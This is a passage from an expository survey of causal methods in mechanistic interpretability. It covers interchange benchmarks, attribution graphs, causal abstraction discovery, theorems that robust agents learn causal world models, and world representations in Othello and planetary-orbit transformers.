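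Mueller and colleagues also found that supervised probes identified the four concepts substantially better than SAEs did. They recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for. Probes also became less accurate when two concepts had a correlation above 0.5 in the training data, so even labeled data needs varied examples.

### Benchmarks for causal features

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares supervised and unsupervised methods by interchange accuracy. In one task, a model answers a question with four options, and the variable is the position of the correct option. If researchers swap in the position from a question whose fourth option is correct, the model should choose the fourth option of the base question, whatever its label. In another task, the variable is the carry in two-digit addition.

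The table shows the results Muratore and Mathis report for Gemma-2-2B. Each entry is the average accuracy over the model's layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

| What researchers swap | Position, simple questions | Position, science questions | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |
| All the activations | 44 (77) | 43 (74) | 29 (35) |
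| Selected single activations | 63 (84) | 63 (80) | 33 (43) |
| Selected SAE features | 51 (65) | 54 (70) | 32 (44) |
| A subspace found by DAS | 77 (93) | 76 (88) | 31 (35) |

DAS did best on the position of the answer, and SAE features did worse than single activations. DAS has an advantage because its training directly maximises agreement with the algorithm on this kind of swap. But researchers also used the task to select both the SAE features and the single activations, so a lack of supervision does not explain the gap between them.

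No method did well on the carry in this model. The model may not compute a carry the way the algorithm assumes, or the methods may have failed to find it. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS averaged 54% and SAE features averaged 38%.

Muratore and Mathis also tested whether a subspace still works when the question format changes. They trained subspaces for the answer's position on questions labelled with capital letters, then changed the labels without retraining. With lowercase letters, every swap worked. Swapping from a question labelled with digits into one labelled with capital letters worked 92–96% of the time. But when the base question had digits, the swap worked only 45–49% of the time, although the model answers such questions correctly 95% of the time. The subspace seems to hold the position in both formats, but with digits the model's answer does not depend on it alone. Their proposed method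 and DAS gave similar results.

It also matters whether the algorithm predicts the correct answer or the model's answer. When Gemma-2-2B answers a science question wrongly, its activations should carry the wrong answer, so an algorithm that always predicts the correct one can describe the model poorly. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace to transfer correct answers and another to transfer the model's own probabilities for the four options. On 111 pairs in which the model had answered the source question wrongly, the first subspace transferred the model's answer 72% of the time and the second 86%.

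### Stating the assumptions

Each of these tests supports a causal conclusion only under assumptions, and researchers seldom list them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, compare this with econometrics, where papers are expected to state the assumptions behind a causal claim. They give examples for each method:

- **Patching** assumes that the patched components account for all the causal routes, that the patch does not open a dormant one, and that the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest.
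- **SAEs** must recover the network's own features, and each feature must represent a single concept that does not break down into simpler ones.
- **Causal abstraction** assumes that the alignment holds under intervention and that the search has not found a statistical accident.
- **Probing followed by ablation** assumes that the concept is in a small part of the activations and that the ablation removes all of it.

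Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section that states such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. In eight, a test score such as interchange accuracy wholly or partly replaced an argument that the score identifies a cause. They chose the papers themselves, and only one person classified them, so the figures are not estimates for the whole field. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but it relied on titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one.

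They propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. A researcher who reports an interchange accuracy of 90% could state that the map is linear, repeat the search on a network with random weights, and report the score on names or formats that did not appear in training. If the random network also scored 90%, the result would not be evidence that training had given the model the proposed algorithm.

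## Learning a causal graph from a network's internal variables

Swapping or ablating a feature shows what that feature does to the output. To explain how a network produces a behaviour, researchers also want a causal graph of how its features affect each other.

A network's architecture already provides part of this graph. Each layer computes its activations from earlier layers, so an activation at layer 5 can affect layer 6 but not layer 4. Researchers don't need an independence test to find that direction. They can also record every activation and read every weight.

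A network's full causal graph is too large to be an explanation. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons in 48 layers, which allows nearly two billion arrows between neighbouring layers alone. Most of the neurons have no obvious meaning, and most of the arrows make little difference to any particular output. Researchers therefore still have to find the right variables and the arrows that matter.

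### Where direction stays open

Suppose an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature at the same layer are correlated. Neither causes the other, because the network computes both from earlier layers. Setting one to zero does not change the other.

Some methods nevertheless draw arrows between features of one layer. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) train an SAE together with a graph in which each feature can have several "parents". The parents must nearly always be active when the child is, and together they must resemble the child's contribution to the activations. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. An arrow from "animal" to "dog" means that "animal" is the broader concept. Shen and colleagues report that adding or ablating their features controls the model better than using ordinary SAE features, but this doesn't test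 the arrows between the features.

When two concepts each appear at many layers, the order of the layers may also fail to give a single causal direction between them. Sentiment at layer 3 might affect topic at layer 6, while topic at layer 3 might affect sentiment at layer 6. Even a clear direction inside the network can be the reverse of the one in the world, as when CLIP infers a bird's species from its colour, although it is the species that influences the colour.

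Researchers have tried several ways to get a smaller graph:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Independence tests on attention | The attention weights for one text | A graph of that text's tokens |
| Causal abstraction discovery | Activations for many inputs | A few hidden factors and a graph that connects them |
| Attribution graphs | One prompt, a dictionary of features and the network's weights | A graph from the prompt through the features to the output |

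### Independence tests on attention

Nearly all language models are transformers, in which information moves between tokens through a step called attention. For each token, the model computes a set of positive weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of values from the tokens in the text. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, argue that these weights contain a causal graph of the tokens. Their derivation compares two equations:

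1. **Attention.** The outputs are Z = AV, where A contains the attention weights and V the values. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of the outputs is AAᵀ.
2. **Structural equations.** A linear system with Gaussian noise is X = GX + ΛU, where G contains the direct effects, U is the noise and Λ scales it. Solving for X gives X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU. The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the effects along every path. For example, if raising one variable by 1 raises a second by 2, and raising the second by 1 raises a third by 3, the first affects the third by 6 along that path.

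Both equations multiply a matrix by a list of inputs. Rohekar and colleagues therefore treat A as the matrix of total effects and the values as the noise. They compute correlations from AAᵀ and give them to an algorithm that infers causal structure from conditional independences, as the PC algorithm does, but also allows for hidden confounders.

Suppose a text has three tokens. The first two attend almost entirely to themselves, and the third gives weights of 0.5 to the first token, 0.3 to the second and 0.2 to itself. The covariance of two tokens is the sum of the products of their attention weights. This covariance is close to 0 for the first two tokens, while the third has a correlation of about 0.81 with the first and 0.49 with the second. This is the flagpole pattern, so the algorithm draws arrows from the first two tokens to the third.

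Rohekar and colleagues prove that a sound algorithm of this kind finds a set of equivalent graphs that includes the true one. The true graph is the one that produced the sequence, such as the influences on a person's choice of films. The proof assumes the Causal Markov condition and faithfulness, and that the last layer represents each input token uniquely. Each sequence can have its own graph, so the method needs only one sequence, whereas the PC algorithm needs many samples from the same system.

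Two steps in the derivation are doubtful. First, the paper uses the central limit theorem to argue that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated. That theorem explains why sums of many small influences are nearly Gaussian, but it doesn't make them uncorrelated, and by the last layer earlier attention has already mixed information between tokens. Second, attention weights are positive, so every entry of AAᵀ is positive, and no two tokens can be negatively correlated or exactly independent before conditioning. Whether the algorithm finds two tokens independent at that stage therefore depends on a threshold.

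The experiments use the graphs to explain predictions. In the first, BERT, an early language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers used the graph to guide a search for the smallest set of tokens whose removal would change the classification, and compared this with two searches that use the attention weights directly. The table shows the average number of tokens in the set, based on 25,000 reviews for each length.

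| Search method | 20-token reviews | 40-token reviews | 60-token reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 5.5 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| Attention weights, with a check on each token | 3.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Causal graph | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

For one negative review, the graph-based method selected "bad" and "but", while the other methods selected "bad" along with "pizza" or "cinema". In a second experiment, on a film recommendation model, the graph-based method produced a smaller set than the plain attention search in about 25% of sessions and a larger one in 10%.

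Removing tokens is an intervention, so these results are evidence that the graph helps find which tokens affect the output. They do not test the arrows between the other tokens. Testing those would require changing one token and checking its effect on another, or using texts with a known causal graph.

### Discovering a causal abstraction

Causal abstraction normally starts with a person proposing an algorithm, which is difficult for a task nobody fully understands, such as predicting how a protein folds. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) instead try to learn a simpler model of the network from its activations.

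They assume that neurons affect each other only through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor is a function of some neurons and affects others. Suppose that neurons 1 to 3 are in one layer and neurons 4 to 6 are in the next. Factor P depends on neurons 1 and 2 and affects 4 and 5. Factor Q depends on neurons 2 and 3 and affects 5 and 6. The arrows between neurons are then:

| | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
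|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neuron 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

This table has a Boolean rank of 2, because two factors are enough to produce it. Saulus and colleagues use "anchors" to recover the factors from the table. Neuron 1 is an anchor because it affects only P, so its row lists exactly the neurons that P affects. Neuron 4 is an anchor because only P affects it, so its column lists exactly the neurons that P depends on. Neurons 3 and 6 do the same for Q.

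We can identify the anchors from the table because an anchor's row contains no smaller nonempty row. Neuron 2 is not an anchor, since its row contains the rows for neurons 1 and 3. The researchers prove that if every factor has an anchor on each side, the table determines the factors uniquely, apart from their order.

Another theorem covers interventions that fix some of the network's neurons. If the assumed structure is correct, translating the intervention into a change to the factors and running only the small model gives the same factor values as running the full network and computing the factors from its neurons. A correct graph would therefore predict the effects of new interventions.

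In practice, the method has to learn both the factors and the arrows between neurons. It fits a model that predicts each neuron from the factors, while limiting the number of connections and requiring every factor to have anchors. For a neural network, it can also require each factor to depend only on neurons in earlier layers than the neurons it affects. The user has to supply the right number of factors.

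The guarantee for learning the arrows assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Ordinary networks violate faithfulness because they have no noise. The activations at layer 1 completely determine those at layer 2, so once we know layer 1, observing layer 2 cannot help predict layer 3. Layers 2 and 3 are therefore independent given layer 1, even though layer 2 causes layer 3. The guarantee does not apply to these networks, although the method may still work on them.

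In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83, in cases where theory allows a perfect score. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random mixtures of the true factors scored between 0.64 and 0.70 in the six settings for which the paper gives a comparison. The method scored between 0.73 and 0.93 in those settings.

The researchers also trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6. A person might do this by checking divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately. The method learned three factors from each network's 96 activations for new numbers. On a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships, the factors' average match was 0.72 for relevant concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2.

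The evidence for a separate check of divisibility by 3 is much weaker, with a match of only 0.32. Among whole numbers, divisibility by 3 has a correlation of 0.63 with divisibility by 6, so a factor that only tracked the network's answer would match divisibility by 3 better than this one does. Divisibility by 2 has a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6, well below the 0.80 match for its factor, so that factor probably represents something more than the answer. The comparison with divisibility by 7 can't show whether a factor represents more than the answer, because divisibility by 7 is unrelated to the answer.

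These are all correlations. Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to change a learned factor in a real network and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input. Each transcoder feature is computed from the activations at one layer and can contribute to every later layer.

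In one example, the prompt names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and gives the first letter of its acronym, and the model completes it with "DAG". The graph contains paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, then to a feature for saying "DAG", and then to the output.

The strength of an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by how much each unit of that activation changes the target feature's input. If the source has an activation of 2, and raising it by 1 would raise the target's input by 0.5, the edge has a strength of 1. A feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of the edges that lead to it.

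The effects add up this way because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt, so the graph omits any effect a feature has on where the model attends. "National" has little influence in the graph, probably because it works mainly through attention. A graph can still have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the less important parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of 10, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by only 20%.

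The transcoder is only an approximation. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest one on prompts that an 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence. When it replaced the matching parts of the model, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of these prompts. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. But the corrected model can produce the same output by a different mechanism, so they also change individual features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph. They describe the results as "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations.

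Using the weights alone, without a particular prompt, makes it harder to tell which edges matter. A layer has fewer dimensions than features, so features share them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this sharing can produce large weights between features that never interact on real data. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together.

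### Edges that are decided at the margin

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested how well attribution graphs between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) predict the effect of changing a feature. Most of the tests used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features. The usual graph assumes that the same features stay selected after the change.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the two features with the highest scores, and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score to 2.8. The second feature then falls from 3 to 0, and the third rises from 0 to 2.9. The usual graph predicts the scores correctly, but it also predicts that the second feature will fall only to 2.8 and the third will stay at 0, so it misses almost all of the change in the features.

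Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change.

Li proposes a "margin graph", which predicts all the new scores and then selects the top features again. The table gives the median error relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

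| SAEs and intervention | Usual graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, feature removed | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, feature reduced by 10% | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| ReLU, feature removed | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The TopK figures come from one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, and the ReLU figures from a closely related model. ReLU SAEs keep every feature with a positive score, so a feature's score is near zero when it turns on or off. The TopK rule therefore causes most of the problem, which nearly disappears for small interventions. The transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* use the JumpReLU rule, so these figures may not apply to them.

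The margin graph predicts the model's output less accurately than the usual graph. Li inserted each graph's predicted features into the model and measured the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. Predicting no change, which requires no graph, gave a lower error than the margin graph, at 0.237.

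A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a model's activations imperfectly. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction changes more than the activations do, and the reconstruction error changes in the opposite direction to compensate. Inserting only the new features leaves out that compensation. Much of the switching between features therefore reflects how the SAE represents the activations and has little effect on what the model does next.

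The graphs also depend on the SAE's random starting point. Li translated graphs from one training run into the features of another. The translation recovered 85% of a graph with all of the second run's features, but only 47% with the selected ones. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. So two runs can contain much the same connections but produce different graphs, because slightly different features pass the cutoff.

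Larger components seem to be more stable. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. Patching a single attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, fully restored the model's preference for the right name, and almost fully restored it when the prompts were reworded. SAE features for particular names still responded to those names after the rewording, but ablating them had much less effect. Even with the original wording, ablating 15 of these features at once left the model choosing the right name 98% of the time. An edge from such a feature to the output may therefore poorly predict the effects of interventions on new prompts.

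### Changing priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely by breaking the network into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He attributes the shift to current safety needs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers need other ways to detect misbehaviour, and they increasingly have to investigate incidents that have already happened.

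Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. These decisions reflect what the teams consider urgent, so they are at most indirect evidence about whether a complete causal graph is possible.

Some researchers are still optimistic about interpreting networks in detail. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. If he is right, neurons may be better variables for a causal graph than most researchers thought, but the edges between them would still be unknown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind counters that a neuron with a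 clear meaning, such as "pointed objects", could still do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

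## Whether internal features correspond to causes in the world

Swaps and ablations can show that a feature is an internal cause of a network's output. Finding out whether the feature also corresponds to a cause in the world requires comparing the network with the system that produced its data.

### What would count as correspondence

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose conditions for saying that a network contains a model of the world. Some simple function, usually a linear one, must turn the activations into a simplified description of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. No equally simple function of the raw input may give the same description, since otherwise the description was already in the data. For example, a linear function of counts of which words occur near each other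 already gives the rough locations of cities, so finding those locations in a language model's activations does not show that the model computed them.

These conditions concern the current state of the world, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the effects of actions to future work. Causal correspondence also requires the network's variables to respond to one another as the world's variables do under intervention.

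Suppose a network has features for rain and wet grass, as in the earlier spring example. Wet grass is evidence of rain, so a network given the information that the grass was wet should raise its probability of rain from 50% to 80%. A feature for an effect can therefore influence a feature for its cause as part of a correct inference. Because of this, raising the wet-grass feature and checking that the rain feature stays the same is too crude a test, even though wetting the grass does not cause rain.

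A better test compares the network's probability of rain after two inputs. It should rise to 80% after "the grass was wet this morning" but stay at 50% after "I hosed the lawn until the grass was wet". A network that had learned only the correlation would give 80% both times.

Nobody knows the true variables behind real text, so Joshi and colleagues suggest asking what an investigator can do with a representation. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. This is sensible advice for steering a model, but it doesn't settle whether a feature tracks a cause or only something correlated with it.

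### Why a robust agent needs a causal model

There is a theoretical argument that some networks must pass such a test. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. An "agent" here is any system that chooses outputs to maximise a score, including a classifier.

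The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent chooses footwear for a walk across the lawn. Boots score 1 on wet grass and 0 on dry grass, and shoes score the reverse. We know these scores and can see the agent's choices, but we cannot see the weather or the grass. We want to find P(wet grass | do(rain)).

1. Tell the agent that someone will force rain with probability q, and will otherwise keep the grass dry.
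2. If q is 0, shoes are the better choice. If q is 1, boots are better, because rain wets the grass 80% of the time.
3. Raise q until the agent switches to boots. The grass is wet with probability 0.8q, so an optimal agent switches when 0.8q reaches 0.5, which happens at q = 0.625.
4. Work backwards. A switch at 0.625 implies that P(wet grass given do(rain)) is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

A similar bet, mixing forced dry weather with forced wet grass, gives P(wet grass given do(no rain)) = 0.2. The two probabilities differ, so rain affects the grass. If a common cause explained the whole correlation, both would be 0.5.

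The full proof repeats this with other mixtures and recovers the graph and probabilities for everything that affects the score. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition. To control the score despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the score's direct causes affect the score, then what affects those causes and how, and so on back through the graph.

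The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent does well after every "local" intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others (for example, by fixing its value), and after every random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent knows which intervention took place.
- The variables include all common causes.
- The best choice depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's choice does not affect the environmental variables that determine its score.

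*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the last assumption, which excluded most robots. The second assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

There are still exceptions. For instance, the agent has no reason to respond to a variable that changes only the spread of the score and not its average. Richens and Everitt prove that such cases have probability zero when the environment's parameters come from a smooth distribution. This is also the usual defence of faithfulness, and in both cases it is weaker when design or evolution has tuned the parameters.

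When an agent scores slightly below the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak arrows may be impossible to recover.

The conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. It is less surprising than it sounds, because an agent that responds correctly to every intervention already has a great deal of causal knowledge. The surprising part is that one agent's choices, made to optimize a single score, reveal the causal relations among variables that nobody observes. The theorem doesn't show that any existing network is this robust. Perhaps its more useful implication is that no training method can guarantee this kind of robustness if the training data and other assumptions don't determine the causal direction.

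### Agents with long-term goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Here the world model is the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken.

Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door succeeds with probability 0.7. We let it choose between two goals, succeeding more than k times in 100 attempts or succeeding at most k times. Its first action shows which goal it chose. An optimal robot switches from the first goal to the second when k reaches 70, so we can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

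If P is the true probability, n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also prove that no comparable result holds for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

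In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of the state or randomise their choices, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half.

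These results show that an agent's behaviour encodes the effects of its own actions, but they give weaker support to the idea that agents learn causal direction. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in a given environment optimally without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, because almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either direction. The agent does need that knowledge to adapt to new environments.

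These theorems concern what an agent's behaviour encodes and do not locate a causal model in particular activations. A huge lookup table could list the right footwear for every possible intervention. We could recover the full causal graph from its entries, yet no part of the table would represent rain. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly think it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of noughts and crosses if it plays from a table of move sequences. Finding out whether a network has separate internal variables requires looking inside it.

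### A board inside a game-playing network

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of the squares played, without the board or the rules.

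The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The researchers then retrained it after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate on test games was still only 0.02%, so the network could not have been relying on memorised games.

A two-layer probe could predict the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed, and counted the mistakes in the network's predicted moves, treating the legal moves on the changed board as correct.

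| Board after the change | Average mistakes without editing | Average mistakes with editing |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is more impressive because the training games contained no such boards, so the network could not have learned the right moves for them by correlating those boards with moves.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, because it was nonlinear, worked out the board itself when the network had not. Linear probes had error rates above 20% in the 2022 experiments. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Editing along these linear directions also changes the predicted moves correctly,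 which largely answers the objection.

The model's internal board therefore affects its predictions much as the real board affects which moves are legal. This is good evidence that the model's features correspond to one causal relation in the world. It does not show whether they also correspond to how moves change the board, because Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the activations only at the latest move and checked only the prediction for the next one. A fuller test would continue the game from the edited board and check that later moves flipped the right discs.

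*MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks trained on more than one version of Othello's rules. Even when the probe directions for two versions were only moderately similar, a probe trained on the classic game could edit boards in the other version about as accurately. Comparing probe directions can therefore understate how much of a representation two tasks share.

### When the board does not carry over to new tasks

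Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks use the Othello board when they learn a new task. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on a small sample of games with these labels. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for different games that reach the same board, and often give different answers for different boards. Each of these behaviors is scored separately, and a perfect score is 1.

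| Transformer | Treats the same board alike | Distinguishes different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to play the game did not improve the transformer on either measure, and made it worse on the second. Four other types of network improved on the first measure after learning the game. All the trained networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, which makes sense because their original training never rewarded them for telling such boards apart.

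This is consistent with the editing experiments, which show that a network uses the board to predict moves. It suggests that a feature can correspond to a variable in the world for one task even if the network doesn't rely on that feature when it learns another task.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues found a larger gap in physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets, recorded at regular intervals, in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the positions.

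In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, giving it 1% of the true values for our solar system, and its predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law when applied to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

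In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on exact coordinates in a simpler simulation with one planet. They added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then scored how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from the activations, with 1 being a perfect score.

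| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network has a long record of past positions, it seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have done. When it has only two positions, it seems to compute the force, as in Newton's theory.

The difference would matter after an intervention. If a collision knocked the planet into a new orbit, most of a long record would describe the old ellipse, but the force would still depend on the planet's current position. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that only the force-based network could cope with very unfamiliar situations. Their evidence comes from probing the networks, not intervening on them.

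The networks with longer records made more accurate predictions. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour networks that learn the ellipse rather than the force, at least on undisturbed orbits. The researchers got networks to learn the force only by withholding information, and they knew to do this because they already knew Newton's laws.

### Looking for a known causal graph

Othello and orbits each have one well-understood mechanism. Other researchers generate data from many random causal graphs and check whether a transformer's internal workings match those graphs.

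*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) examines TabPFN v2, a pretrained transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. The researchers simulated 300 systems with linear mechanisms and 300 with nonlinear ones, each with 5 to 12 variables, and compared the network's attention weights with the true graphs. The match changed abruptly at the fourth of the 12 layers. In the last few layers, the attention weights indicated the target's direct causes well. The arrows among the other variables were harder to find because the information was spread over several attention heads.

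This is evidence that the network distinguishes direct causes from other columns. But direct causes are often among the best predictors, and attention weights alone don't show what the network would do if someone intervened on one of the variables.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does include interventions. It derives a causal graph from a transformer's gradients, which measure how sensitive each prediction is to each input. The researchers then changed each input by one standard deviation and measured the average effect on the predictions. These effects closely matched the gradients, especially for linear systems, where the transformer had also learned the true graph more accurately.

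If a network predicted rain from wet grass, changing the grass input would change the prediction, and the gradient would reflect this dependence, even though wet grass doesn't cause rain. Only a comparison with the true causal graph can show that the dependence runs in the causal direction.

### Causal parrots

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that these models may be "causal parrots", which answer causal questions by repeating causal statements from their training data. For example, a model trained on many sentences about how altitude affects temperature can name the cause without inferring it from measurements. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that language models did very well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about whether the reasoning was genuine.

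One reply, made in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), is that patterns in scientific text track real causal structure because the writers understand that structure. Many of those writers are also reporting experiments. A model trained on the report of a drug trial, for example, receives the result of an intervention even though it never carried one out.

This makes text very different from a table of measurements. Liu, Gong and colleagues' theorem about next-token prediction holds regardless of which concepts cause which. Suppose every text recorded only whether it had rained and whether the grass was wet. A world where rain wets the grass and a world where wet grass brings rain could produce the same texts, so a perfect predictor could have the same activations in both. Texts about people hosing their lawns would distinguish the two worlds.

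The reply explains how a language model could acquire correct causal information without experimenting, but it does not show that the model can do more than repeat that information. A model that relies on its sources will also copy their mistakes. Testing the model on systems that nobody has written about would help show whether it can do more, because it would have no causal information about them to repeat.

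*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Its models train on a continual supply of newly generated causal systems, so there is no fixed set of facts to memorise. Each question supplies four records of evidence and asks what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. In the 50 systems used for evaluation, raising X raises Y, but a strong confounder makes the two negatively correlated, so a model that relied on the correlation would get the direction of the effect wrong.
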